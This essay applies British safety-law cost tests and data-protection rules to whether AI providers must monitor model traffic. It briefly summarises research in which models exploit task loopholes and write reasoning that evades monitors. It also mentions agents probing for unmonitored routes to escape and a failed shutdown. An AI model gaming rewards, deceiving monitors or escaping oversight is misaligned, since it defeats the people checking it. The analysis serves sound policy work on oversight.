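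Between January 2018 and April 2024, the automated system at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, did not check 92% of the bank's transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, according to the Justice Department announcement in the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. The International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* reports that the unmonitored share was 74% by value, so the monitored transactions were, on average, about four times as large as the unmonitored ones. An AI provider's coverage figure could depend just as much on whether it counts exchanges or tokens. A provider that monitors 8% of exchanges might be monitoring a quarter of all tokens.

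People at the bank had known about the gaps for years. In 2012 staff proposed monitoring domestic transfers on the ACH network, which carries wages and bill payments, but a senior manager rejected the idea. The system continued to miss 98% of those transfers, along with nearly all cheques and similar instruments.

The bank monitored payments made through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, but it used rules designed for wire transfers. One rule raised an alert only if an account received at least $10,000 within five business days, while Zelle had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 over thirty days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month. An AI provider could similarly report that it monitors all its traffic while using a threshold so high that it flags almost nothing.

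FinCEN linked the gaps to serious crimes. A supposed heating and air-conditioning company moved more than $3.5 million through its accounts in nine months, although it had told the bank it sold at most $500,000 a year. The payments included hundreds of air tickets and visa services, which FinCEN considered clear signs of human trafficking. The bank reported the company only after law enforcement prompted it.

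### What the orders say about cost

As TD Bank grew, its managers held spending on anti-money-laundering controls roughly level, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". Two of the managers responsible for those controls listed following the policy as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. In 2021 management told staff that new monitoring rules were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. FinCEN found that the bank knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers.

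Computing power was a small part of the expense. The bank refused one request for more memory because of the cost, but its main constraint was having too few people to investigate alerts. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. It dropped a plan to add Zelle to some of its terrorist-financing rules because the change would have produced too many alerts. For high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would have no impact or would reduce false alarms. When the bank tested a replacement system that covered more transactions, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff. An AI provider with nearly free probes will face the same temptation to set its thresholds by how many cases its reviewers can handle.

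FinCEN counted the savings against the bank, as a financial gain from breaking the law and an unfair advantage over competitors, and penalized it $1.3 billion. The Justice Department took about $1.89 billion, and two banking regulators imposed $573.5 million between them. The agencies credited some of these payments against each other, so the bank paid roughly $3 billion in total, more than its $2.3 billion profit for 2023. It must also pay for an independent monitor for four years and a review of transactions going back to 2018. Regulators capped the total assets of its US banks at $434 billion (Axios, *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case*, 2024). The bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges, but it neither admits nor denies the parts of FinCEN's account that go beyond its plea agreements.

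Failing to keep records, as TD Bank did, would be just as damaging for an AI provider. The bank told a regulator that it had left ACH transfers unmonitored because it considered them low risk, but it could not find any document containing that analysis. The National Coal Board lost Edwards for a similar reason. TD Bank also stopped changing its monitoring rules while it upgraded its software, then limited changes for another four years while it replaced the system. A provider that expects a better monitor next year would be unwise to leave a known gap open while it waits.

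The comparison with banks is weaker on the duty itself, because Congress told banks to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and no law gives AI providers such a specific instruction. FinCEN's use of peers' spending could also mislead a regulator who copied it for AI, since a provider that replaced a classifier with a probe might spend a twenty-fifth as much on computing as a competitor and catch just as much harm. TD Bank's low spending counted against it because the bank knew what its system was missing.

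### Ofcom's rules on matching known images

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. It publishes codes of measures that platforms can take to meet their duties under the Act. These codes have much the same legal effect as HSE's Approved Codes of Practice. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The first codes, from December 2024, include hash matching for child sexual abuse material. Software turns each uploaded image into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and compares it with a list of hashes of known illegal images. Perceptual hashing can still match an image after someone has cropped or recompressed it. The software has to process every image within the measure's scope, but staff look at only some of the matches.

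Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) estimates the costs and benefits for three hypothetical services. Building the system would cost between £17,000 and £339,000 whatever the size of the service, and running it would cost more for larger ones. The last column is the ten-year cost divided by the ten-year benefit.

| Service | Yearly running cost | Cost over ten years | Benefit over ten years | Cost ÷ benefit |
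|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-sharing, 70,000 monthly UK users | £8,000–£91,000 | £73,000–£997,000 | £527,000 | 0.14–1.9 |
| High risk, 700,000 users | £33,000–£150,000 | £262,000–£1.4 million | £2.8 million | 0.09–0.5 |
| Medium risk, 7 million users | £118,000–£224,000 | £883,000–£2.0 million | £6.2 million | 0.14–0.3 |

Ofcom estimated the benefit from police data. A high-risk service with 700,000 users would make about 32 reports a year that police could act on. Roughly one such report in ten leads to police protecting a child from abuse, so the service would protect about three children a year. Valuing each case at £107,731, the Home Office's estimate adjusted for inflation, gives a benefit of about £314,000 a year. Ofcom had no monetary value for any other benefit, such as sparing victims the knowledge that people are still sharing the images, so it left those out. AI providers have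 no comparable figures for poisonings or cyberattacks, but they could start collecting them by recording what happened after each report they made.

For the middle service, Ofcom estimates that maintenance costs £4,000 to £85,000 a year and human review £18,000 to £55,000. The remaining £10,000 or so is for software, hardware and data. Even with well-established technology for finding exact or near copies, engineers and reviewers cost more than the matching.

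### Which services Ofcom exempts

The 2024 code applies to services with more than 7 million monthly UK users if they have a medium or high risk of hosting abuse images. It applies to smaller services only if they are high-risk and either have more than 700,000 users or offer file storage or sharing. A high-risk discussion forum with 500,000 users is therefore exempt.

HSE makes no allowance for a company's ability to pay, whereas Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* accepts that services differ widely in "size, capacity, and risks". If the high-risk service in the middle row were a tenth of the size, matching would prevent about £31,000 of harm a year. If its costs were like those in the first row, running the matching would cost at most about three times the benefit, or four times with the building cost spread over ten years. Ofcom exempts that service, but HSE's test would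 require it to run the matching if the disproportion factor were 10.

The user thresholds reflect the benefit of matching as well as its affordability. A smaller service usually hosts fewer illegal images, so matching prevents less harm there, even though the system costs the same to build. HSE's test also takes account of this, but Ofcom sets one threshold for everyone in advance, while HSE expects each company to do its own calculation.

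Ofcom first proposed to exempt file-sharing services with fewer than 70,000 users as well. It dropped that exemption partly because offenders could move to the smallest services, some of which already hosted far more abuse material than the service in its model. It had also become less worried that the organisations supplying the hash lists could not meet demand. Ofcom thus treated the risk that users would go elsewhere as a reason to extend the rule. If an AI provider argues that its monitor is pointless because blocked users will switch to a competitor, a regulator may respond by requiring the competitor to monitor too.

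Ofcom has sometimes secured changes from file-sharing services without fining them. After it found serious compliance concerns at 1Fichier.com and Gofile.io, both services introduced perceptual hash matching and Ofcom took no further action against them, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations*.

### Detecting material nobody has seen before

Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already identified. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), published on 16 November 2026, goes further and recommends that certain services use technology to detect abuse images that are not on any list. It also extends hash matching to terrorist content, after Ofcom decided in May to recommend it for intimate images shared without consent. Murray (2026), the responsible minister, put the new measures before Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*.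 If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue them, and they take effect 21 days later.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom also dropped a 2025 proposal for platforms to detect fraud automatically, because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect child abuse images. It will consult on a broader range of harms in spring 2027. Martin also reports that a platform can avoid the required measures if they would materially compromise its security, but high cost alone is not a sufficient defence.

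The new detection rule covers only content that users share publicly, because the Act restricts Ofcom from recommending such technology for private communications. Ofcom assumed in its 2024 estimate that this restriction excluded 60% of the reports that police could act on. Ofcom can separately issue a technology notice ordering a company to scan private messages for child abuse material, but only with software that meets government accuracy standards. Those standards came into force in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met them.

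AI monitors are much more like the detectors for unknown images than like hash matching. There is no list of dangerous conversations to match against, so the monitor has to judge what each new conversation means. Most chatbot conversations are also private in the ordinary sense, whereas Ofcom's codes cover platforms where users share content with one another. The codes are therefore good evidence that a regulator will require automated checks at scale once the checks are accurate, but weaker evidence that it would require an AI provider to read every conversation.

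### Data security and the falling cost of protection

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires an organisation to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. When choosing these measures, it must consider "the state of the art" and "the costs of implementation", along with the nature of the data and the likelihood and severity of harm. The article sets no ratio of cost to benefit. But because technology and cost are both factors, the measures required can change as protection improves and gets cheaper.

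The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforced data protection law in Britain, applied Article 32 to British Airways in October 2020. In June 2018 an attacker had entered the airline's network using the login of a supplier's employee. The attacker later altered the airline's website so that it copied customers' payment details to another site. The attack may have exposed the data of more than 400,000 people. British Airways did not notice it for over two months, until a third party alerted the airline.

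The ICO listed measures that could have prevented or limited the attack, including restricting what each account could reach, testing the network with simulated attacks, and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It found that none involved excessive cost or technical barriers, and that some were available in the Microsoft operating system the airline already used. It did not estimate each measure's cost or how much harm it would have prevented. An AI company that already has access to its model's activations could face the same criticism for never building a probe.

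The fine was £20 million, down from the £183 million the ICO had first proposed. The ICO took £4 million off because of the pandemic, which had grounded most of the airline's flights. The airline's finances therefore affected the size of the penalty, but not whether it should have had the missing measures.

A later ICO decision has more to do with monitoring. In March 2023 an employee of Capita, an outsourcing company, downloaded a malicious file. Capita's system raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the device, against a target of one hour. By then the attacker had moved through the network, and went on to steal data about 6.6 million people. In October 2025 the ICO fined Capita £14 million, citing an understaffed security team among other failings. Capita had already paid for detection, much as OpenAI had when its shutdown failed in September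 2026.

Article 32 applies directly to AI providers, since they hold a great deal of personal data, and it would support monitoring an agent that could steal that data. It does not cover a model that helps someone make a poison, or require a company to check all its traffic. The British Airways decision is mainly useful on the question of cost, since the regulator found a breach of the law partly because the missing protection was cheap.

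### The EU ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids authorities to impose a general obligation on intermediary services, such as internet providers and social networks, to monitor the information they carry or store. Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, sees Britain as moving away from the EU on this point, because the Online Safety Act's preventive duties involve the kind of monitoring that the EU prohibits. Article 8 does not stop a company from choosing to monitor. It is unclear how far the article protects AI providers, because a model writes its own answers rather than just carrying or storing what users supply.

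The EU's highest court explained the reasons for an earlier version of the ban in Scarlet Extended v SABAM (2011). SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for musicians, wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at the provider's expense. The court held that EU law did not allow such an order, partly because the provider would have had to run a complicated and costly system. The court also relied on customers' right to the protection of their data, and on their freedom to send and receive information, since the filter might block lawful material by mistake. These last two objections would have applied even if filtering had cost nothing.

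The same court allowed narrower orders in Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook (2019). National courts can order a platform to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found unlawful, provided the platform does not have to make its own assessment of each post. Hash matching fits that condition well, but a monitor does not if it has to decide whether a question about toxic chemicals comes from a student or a poisoner.

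### Data protection and promises not to keep data

A provider that wants to monitor everything needs a lawful reason under the GDPR to process what its users write. It must use the data only as necessary for its purpose and keep it no longer than needed. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, religion and sex lives, and such information has extra protection under the GDPR. Preventing serious harm is a strong reason for a check, but the provider still has to consider whether a less intrusive check would work as well.

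Cheap computing can make this problem worse. When checking was expensive, the cost limited how much a company read. A provider that can afford to scan every conversation for help with weapons can also scan for drug use, union organising or criticism of the provider. Only the provider's policies and the law protect users from such scanning.

Some providers also promise not to retain business customers' data, which a hospital or law firm may require before sending a model confidential records. This promise rules out any later review that depends on stored text, including the offline monitoring that AI companies use on their own agents. It also makes it hard to spot someone who spreads a dangerous project over many conversations, each harmless on its own.

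Under the 1974 Act, a provider probably could not use such a promise as a complete excuse, because it chose to make the promise. The business it would lose by changing its terms would count as part of the cost of monitoring. But a provider can hardly be at fault for omitting a check that another statute forbids.

### Whether a probe that stores no text is different

An activation probe can score an exchange while the model is producing the answer, and the provider can then delete both the activations and the text. A provider that has promised not to retain data could therefore keep that promise, unless its contract also rules out automated checks. Nobody reads the conversation, and there is no archive that a thief could steal or a court could demand. This helps when a provider has to show that it chose the least intrusive check that works.

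The probe still processes personal data. The GDPR counts any use of personal data as processing, even brief, automated use, and activations computed from an identifiable person's message are likely to count as data about that person. In a 2020 case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, the EU's highest court considered a law that made telecoms companies automatically analyse their customers' traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. It held that the analysis interfered with privacy whatever happened to the data afterwards, and that governments could require it only during a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review. The ruling concerned compulsory analysis for the state, so it does not prevent a company from running a probe for its own reasons, but it would matter if a European government wanted to require probes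 on all conversations.

If the provider deletes the text and keeps only the probe's score, nobody can tell whether an alarm was false. The remaining record is still sensitive if it shows that a named customer triggered a weapons detector. The provider could instead block flagged answers automatically and keep no record, but it would then learn little from its false alarms.

A cascade can reduce the conflict. In the earlier example of a billion exchanges a day, 5,000 false alarms remained after a second automated stage. If the provider runs both stages before deleting anything and keeps only what both flag, it retains about five exchanges per million. Customers who were promised no retention would have to agree to that exception. A provider that leaves their traffic unmonitored to protect privacy should be ready to explain why it could not at least run a probe that stores nothing.

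## Calculating whether a monitor is required

A provider can now work out whether it must run a particular monitor. This section uses an illustrative case. Its overheads are close to figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their own systems, and its value of preventing a death is close to HSE's latest figure, but the number of deaths is an assumption.

Suppose a provider's model handles one billion exchanges a day, and each costs $0.002 to serve, for a total of $730 million a year. With no monitor, misuse of the model would cause one expected death a year, which the provider values at $3 million. The provider is considering two monitors. A cascade with an overhead of 1% would prevent 60% of the harm. A reviewing model that reads every exchange would have an overhead of 20% and prevent 75%. The 60% and 75% figures already allow for coverage, missed detections and late responses.

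| Illustrative case | Cost per year | Benefit per year | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | $7.3 million | $1.8 million | 4.1 |
| Reviewing model | $146 million | $2.25 million | 65 |
| Extra for the reviewing model over the cascade | $138.7 million | $0.45 million | 308 |

### Testing the two monitors

The provider must run a monitor if

cost ≤ disproportion factor × benefit.

With a factor of 10, the limit for the cascade is 10 × $1.8 million, or $18 million. The cascade costs $7.3 million, so the provider must run it. The limit is also the maximum reasonable spend, here an overhead of 2.5%. In *Application of ALARP cost-benefit analysis to hospital-based radiation protection*, Kotre derived similar formulas from ALARP guidance for protecting hospital staff and the public from radiation.

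The reviewing model would replace the cascade, so the provider compares the extra cost with the extra benefit. It would pay another $138.7 million to prevent another $450,000 of harm. The extra cost is grossly disproportionate because it exceeds ten times the extra benefit, or $4.5 million.

With a factor of 1, as in the Hand formula, the spending limit for the cascade falls to $1.8 million, and the provider can leave the cascade out. The monitor and the danger are the same in both calculations, so the different result comes from the legal test. The cascade becomes required at a factor of 4.1, which is between the 2 that HSE has suggested for low public risks and the 10 for high ones. A provider therefore has to justify its choice of factor as carefully as its cost figures.

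UKOPA works through a fictional example with the same ratio. Extra patrols along a suburban pipeline would cost £2,700 a year and prevent 0.000264 expected casualties a year. That is about £10.2 million per casualty prevented, or 4.1 times the £2.5 million value of preventing a death. Because this is below UKOPA's factor of 10, UKOPA concludes that the operator has not reduced the risk to ALARP.

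### How falling costs change the answer

Suppose the cost of both monitors falls by 70% a year and everything else stays the same. After *t* years, each costs 0.3^*t* times its original price. The provider must run a monitor once

cost × 0.3^*t* ≤ factor × benefit.

Taking natural logarithms (ln) and rearranging gives the break-even date:

*t* = ln(cost ÷ (factor × benefit)) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.3).

The denominator is 1.204. For the cascade with a factor of 1, the fraction in the numerator is 7.3 ÷ 1.8, or 4.06. Its logarithm is 1.40, and dividing that by 1.204 gives about 1.2 years. For the reviewing model's extra cost with a factor of 10, the fraction is 138.7 ÷ 4.5, or 30.8, which gives about 2.8 years.

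If costs fall at this rate, raising the disputed gross disproportion factor from 1 to 10 brings the break-even date forward by ln(10) ÷ 1.204, or 1.9 years, for any monitor. The British test with a factor of 10 would therefore make a monitor compulsory about two years before the Hand formula did.

These dates depend heavily on how fast prices fall. A fall of 70% a year is close to the higher of the two recent estimates for quality-adjusted prices. At 40% a year, close to the lower estimate, the cascade would take 2.7 years to pass the plain test, and the reviewing model would take 6.7 years to pass the test with a factor of 10. The provider gets the saving only if it keeps replacing its monitor with a cheaper one that works as well.

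Reviewers' wages could prevent the cascade from ever passing the plain test. In the earlier example with the same daily traffic, about 52 people reviewed the remaining false alarms, at a cost of roughly $3.9 million a year. Their wages raise the cascade's cost to $11.2 million and the ratio to 6.2, so the provider must still run it if the factor is 10. But wages will not fall by 70% a year, and wages alone are more than twice the $1.8 million benefit. With a factor of 1, the cascade would therefore stay optional even if computing were free, unless the provider reduced its false alarms.

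### The test per exchange

The provider can also do the calculation for a single exchange. Let *n* be the number of exchanges a year, *c* the cost of serving one, *m* the monitoring overhead, *h* the expected harm per exchange in money, *e* the share of harm that the monitor prevents, and *F* the disproportion factor. The provider must run the monitor if

*n* × *m* × *c* ≤ *F* × *n* × *e* × *h*.

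Both sides contain *n*, so it cancels:

*m* × *c* ≤ *F* × *e* × *h*.

In the illustrative case, $3 million of harm spread over 365 billion exchanges is $8.22 per million exchanges. The cascade costs $20 per million and prevents $4.93 of harm. The cost is less than ten times that benefit, or $49.30, so the provider must run the cascade, as before. A competitor with the same kind of users but a hundredth of the traffic would get the same answer, because its cost and its benefit would both be a hundredth as large. Neither the large provider's higher total bill nor the small provider's lower total harm exempts it from running the cascade.

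In *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates safety on Britain's railways, similarly tells inspectors to judge disproportion for each activity that could cause harm. If the precautions for one piece of equipment are proportionate, the company must take them, even if it owns many similar items and the total cost is high. ORR's example compares the cost with a fatal injury and doesn't mention how likely the injury is. An AI provider has to include the probability, because almost any monitor would count as proportionate if the provider compared $0.00002, the cost of checking one exchange, with the full harm of a death.

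Volume no longer cancels out if part of the cost is fixed. If developing the cascade costs $500,000 a year, that adds $1.37 per million exchanges for the large provider but $137 for the competitor with a hundredth of the traffic. The competitor's total of $157 is well above the limit of $49.30.

Traffic volume also affects the result when harm doesn't grow in proportion to use. If traffic grows tenfold because students start using the model for homework, but the number of would-be poisoners stays the same, the cascade costs $73 million and still prevents only $1.8 million of harm. The provider then no longer has to run it on every exchange. A provider should therefore track attempted misuse per million exchanges rather than assume the rate will stay constant as its business grows.

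### Varying the expected harm

The assumption of one death a year could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 in either direction. The table shows the ratio of cost to benefit for each possibility.

| Expected deaths per year (illustrative) | Cascade | Reviewing model compared with no monitor | Reviewing model compared with the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 406 | 6,490 | 30,800 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 649 | 3,080 |
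| 1 | 4.1 | 65 | 308 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 6.5 | 31 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 3.1 |

At 0.1 deaths a year, the provider can leave out the cascade even with a factor of 10. At 10 deaths a year, the cascade costs less than the harm it prevents, so it is required whatever the factor. With a factor of 10, the answer changes at 0.41 deaths a year, so the provider only needs to know whether the true figure is likely to be above or below that.

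The table leaves the factor to the reader, but HSE thinks the factor should rise with the risk. Goose (2006), in *Gross Disproportion, Step by Step*, suggested a formula for this. He worked for HSE but was giving his own views. His formula uses the average number of deaths per accident (*N*), the expected deaths per year (*E*), and the number of deaths in the worst accident divided by the average (*V*):

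factor = 3 + log *N* × log(100,000 × *E*) × log *V*.

The logarithms are to base 10, and any below 1 counts as 1. If each misuse kills one person, the formula gives a disproportion factor of 6 for 0.01 expected deaths a year, 8 for one and 10 for 100. The harm in the table varies by a factor of 10,000, but the disproportion factor less than doubles. The estimate of harm therefore matters far more than the choice of disproportion factor within this range.

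The formula gives a higher factor when the same expected harm comes from rarer, larger accidents. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 that an attack kills 1,000 people is also one expected death a year, but its factor is 18. HSE considers any factor above 10 unlikely. Goose designed the formula for chemical sites and did not claim it was scientifically true. In the illustrative case, the cascade passes and the reviewing model fails whether the factor is 8, 10 or 18.

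### Choosing between monitors that pass

If the expected harm is 10 deaths a year and the factor is 10, the reviewing model passes if the provider compares it with having no monitor (a ratio of 6.5) but fails if the comparison is with the cascade (a ratio of 31). The provider must therefore spend $146 million a year under the first comparison and $7.3 million under the second.

HSE tells its inspectors to compare every option with the present situation. If several options are reasonably practicable, the duty-holder must choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk. HSE says the law does not allow a duty-holder to accept "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". A provider that has no monitor would therefore have to run the reviewing model, although the cascade achieves four-fifths of the benefit at a twentieth of the cost. UKOPA's examples use the same method, comparing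 thicker pipe with the existing pipeline rather than with the cheaper option of covering the pipeline with protective slabs.

Oddly, this rule can require a provider that has done nothing to spend twenty times as much as one that acted early. If a provider already runs the cascade, the cascade is part of its present situation. Adding the reviewing model would cost it another $138.7 million and prevent another 1.5 deaths, about $92 million per death, so it could refuse.

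HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* offers a way round this in its advice on new designs. It recommends starting with the safest option and moving to the next safest only if the first is not reasonably practicable. It adds that "step changes in risk or sacrifice" between options strongly indicate where to stop. Paying twenty times as much for a quarter more benefit looks like such a step. Where a company can't separate the cost of a safety measure from that of building the installation, HSE starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable and compares the others with it. An AI provider can usually separate the two costs, so this exception may not help it.

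The extra-cost comparison better shows whether the money would be well spent, but a provider should calculate both ratios because an inspector may use the other one. The choice also affects the break-even date. With one expected death a year, a factor of 10 and costs falling by 70% a year, the reviewing model breaks even after 2.8 years compared with the cascade, but after 1.6 years compared with no monitor.

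Selective checking can also be the better choice when checking everything is affordable. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) compared ways of checking X-ray images of welds. An inspector could examine every image, at £350 each, or a machine-learning model could screen them all and pass only the most serious suspected defects to the inspector. If the three kinds of defect were equally common, the selective method had the lower expected cost when fewer than about 15.5% of the welds were defective. Misuse of an AI model is far rarer than that, which favours selective checking.

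But Di Francesco and colleagues chose whichever method had the lowest expected cost, which is equivalent to using a disproportion factor of 1. The British test would give more weight to the failures that the selective method misses, so the inspector would more often have to examine every image.

### When a stronger model defeats the old monitor

The cascade's 60% applies to the model it was built for. Stronger models may be harder to monitor, which reduces the benefit even if the cost stays the same. With a factor of 10 and one expected death a year, the cascade stops being compulsory when the share of harm it prevents falls below

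$7.3 million ÷ (10 × $3 million) = 24%.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained models to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks, then had other models read their written reasoning for signs of cheating. Stronger models wrote more convincing reasoning and were harder to catch. Larger monitors caught more cheating, but one with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion.

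*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often weaker AI systems can successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. It rates general ability in Elo points, as in chess. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game but only 10% of the time in a game about hidden flaws in code. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

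These percentages come from games, so they are not forecasts for a real monitor. But if the cascade's share fell to 10%, its benefit would be $300,000 a year and its ratio about 24. The provider could then stop running it, at least until its price fell by more than half.

The provider would still have to consider the reviewing model. With no useful monitor already in place, all of the reviewing model's benefit would be additional. If it still prevented 75% of the harm, its break-even date would therefore be 1.6 years away instead of 2.8.

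A stronger model may also cause more harm. At three expected deaths a year, the cascade would be required even if it prevented only 8% of the harm. The provider would then have to make sure that its staff did not rely on a monitor that missed almost everything. Lord Reid recognised the same danger with the props in Marshall v Gotham.

### Allowing for uncertainty

If a company rejects a measure because of its cost, HSE expects it to recalculate with different assumptions to see whether the answer holds. The inputs can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than this uncertainty, as in the chemical plant example, it is not a convincing reason to reject the measure.

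In the illustrative case, this rule could make the cascade compulsory even if the public risk is low and the factor is 2. The ratio of 4.1 is about twice that factor, so the cascade seems not to be required, but the result would reverse if the harm had been underestimated by a factor of 3. The provider has a much stronger case for leaving out the reviewing model. With a factor of 10, the model's extra cost is about 31 times the limit, so even a tenfold error would not make it compulsory.

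UKOPA describes a closer case, in which protective slabs on a rural pipeline have a ratio of 10.1, just above the factor of 10. It calls this borderline and tells the operator to check that every assumption is adequate and errs on the side of safety. If so, the operator may decide not to install the slabs. Similarly, a provider that has already used the highest plausible estimate of harm should not multiply it by another 3, because that would count the same caution twice.

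Uncertainty also affects the break-even dates. If costs fall by 70% a year, a threefold margin brings each date forward by ln(3) ÷ 1.204, or about 11 months. The provider could therefore justify leaving out the reviewing model for only about 1.9 years, not 2.8. Two experts whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of 1,000 would give break-even dates 5.7 years apart. If costs keep falling at that rate, both will eventually agree that the provider must run the monitor, even if they never agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

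### Running the expensive monitor only on agents

The reviewing model is too expensive to run on everything, but HSE's location-by-location assessment could still make it compulsory where the risk is highest. HSE also allows for measures that apply only at particular times or to particular groups of people, and UKOPA suggests protecting the stretches of pipeline that contribute most to the risk. An AI provider can similarly divide its traffic by type of use. Agents that can run programs or use the internet are an obvious group to monitor first, because they can cause harm directly.

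Suppose such agents account for 1% of the cost of running the model, or $7.3 million a year, but half the expected harm. Replacing the cascade with the reviewing model for these agents would raise the overhead on their traffic from 1% to 20%, at an extra cost of $1.39 million a year. It would prevent another 15% of the agents' $1.5 million in expected harm, or $225,000. Ten times that is $2.25 million, which exceeds the extra cost, so the provider must run the reviewing model on the agents. It can still refuse to run the model on all traffic, which would cost a hundred times as much extra for only twice the extra benefit.

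The same calculation works for any part of the traffic. If a part accounts for a share *s* of the running cost and a share *q* of the harm, the provider must use the reviewing model for it when

*s* × $138.7 million ≤ 10 × *q* × $0.45 million,

which means that *q* ÷ *s* must be at least 31. For the agents, it is 50% ÷ 1%, or 50. If they accounted for 2% of the running cost, it would be 25, and the ratio of cost to benefit would be about 12. That is only slightly above the factor of 10, so the provider could not safely rely on it as an excuse.

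Dividing the traffic should not lower the disproportion factor. Goose calculated a factor of about 12 for a whole chlorine plant but only 5 to 10 for its separate parts, since each part carries less risk. A company could exploit this by dividing a large risk into many small ones. HSE wants duty-holders to assess the whole system first, so the provider should set one factor from the total risk and use it for every part.

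The monitor should also cover everything these agents do. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that a monitor covering 99% of the ways an agent can act is inadequate, because the gaps add up over a long task. If an agent takes *n* independent actions, the chance that at least one goes unmonitored is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or 63% for 100 actions. This overstates the problem for an agent that makes a single harmful mistake, because the chance that the monitor misses that action is still 1%. The problem is more serious if an agent keeps trying different ways to escape, because it needs only one that the monitor doesn't cover.

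A provider can start with the agents and extend the reviewing model later. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* expects companies to consider partial measures and combinations of measures, and accepts that a company may sometimes start with a simple measure it can introduce quickly and add a fuller one later. In the illustrative case, the provider would run the cascade on everything and the reviewing model on the agents. If costs then fell by 70% a year, the threshold for *q* ÷ *s* would fall from 31 to about 9 after one year and below 3 after two, so the provider would have to extend the reviewing model to progressively less dangerous traffic. The rest of the traffic accounts for 99% of the running cost and half the harm, so its *q* ÷ *s* is about 0.5. If the provider treated it as a single part, it would have to run the reviewing model there after about 3.4 years. This is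 later than the 2.8 years for all traffic taken together, because the agents, which supply half the extra benefit, would already have the reviewing model.

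## Reviewing the decision as costs fall

A provider that rightly rejects a monitor this year may break the law by sticking to that decision next year. HSE tells its inspectors that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable, and that good practice can go out of date. It also expects duty-holders to keep good practice under review, so a provider can't simply wait for HSE to announce a new standard.

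In guidance for inspectors of chemical plants and similar sites, HSE described a "continuing duty" to review risks and precautions as technology and knowledge advance. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance, but this makes little difference because the duty comes from the 1974 Act and applies for as long as a company operates.

### Events that should reopen the decision

A new model changes almost every figure in the calculation. Engineers have to refit the probes, the old detection rates may no longer hold, and new abilities can raise the expected harm. The provider should finish its review before release, when adding a monitor is usually cheapest. Giving an existing model new powers, such as running programs, requires the same review.

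The provider also needs to notice when a cheaper monitor appears, and it can prepare by writing down the price at which its decision would change. In the illustrative case, the reviewing model costs $380 more per million exchanges than the cascade, and with a factor of 10 the limit on that extra cost is about $12. To allow for a threefold error in the inputs, the provider should review the decision once a similar monitor costs less than about $37 more than the cascade.

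An incident is evidence of whether the estimate of harm was right. If a provider put the chance of an accident at one in 1,000 a year and the accident happens in the first year, the estimate was probably too low. Near misses are more common and can prompt a review before anyone gets hurt. Incidents at other companies are also evidence. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach, every provider that tested agents with similar tools had a reason to recheck its own coverage.

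When a competitor adopts a monitor, it suggests that the monitor works at scale and that the competitor can afford it, though other companies aren't bound to follow. The provider should find out what it can about the competitor's costs and results, then redo its own figures. If several companies adopt the monitor, HSE may come to recognise it as good practice.

### How often to review

Prices also fall without any single event that would prompt a review, so the provider needs regular reviews too. Six months is a reasonable maximum interval. If prices fall by 40% to 70% a year, roughly the range of recent estimates, a cost figure will be 1.3 to 1.8 times the current cost after six months and 1.7 to 3.3 times after a year. Reviewing every six months keeps this error well below the factor of three that HSE expects in some inputs, while reviewing yearly might not. Reviewing every three months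 would limit the error to a factor of 1.35 but double the work.

Monitoring methods can improve much more suddenly than prices fall. Anthropic cut the overhead of its weapons classifiers from about 23% to about 1% in less than a year, which no price trend would have predicted. A reviewer therefore has to look for new methods as well as update the price of the one in use. Developers typically stop serving a model after sixteen months, so a six-month interval between reviews allows at least two in a model's life.

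Most reviews can be short. If the ratio of cost to benefit is more than about six times the disproportion factor, six months of falling prices combined with a threefold error in the inputs is unlikely to change the answer. A page recording current prices and any new methods is then enough. If the ratio is lower, the provider should repeat the whole calculation.

### Older models still on sale

HSE accepts that a precaution may be reasonably practicable in a new plant but not in an existing one. This depends on how practicable retrofitting is, how much more it costs than designing the measure in, any risks installation creates, and how long the plant will remain in use. The same test applies with different figures, so an older AI model isn't exempt just because of its age.

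Suppose the provider in the illustrative case still sells an older model with no monitor, and fitting the cascade would cost $500,000. With a factor of 10, the limit is $49.30 per million exchanges. Running the cascade uses $20 of that, which leaves $29.30 towards the cost of fitting it. The provider must fit the cascade if it expects the model to handle at least

$500,000 ÷ $29.30 ≈ 17,000 million exchanges

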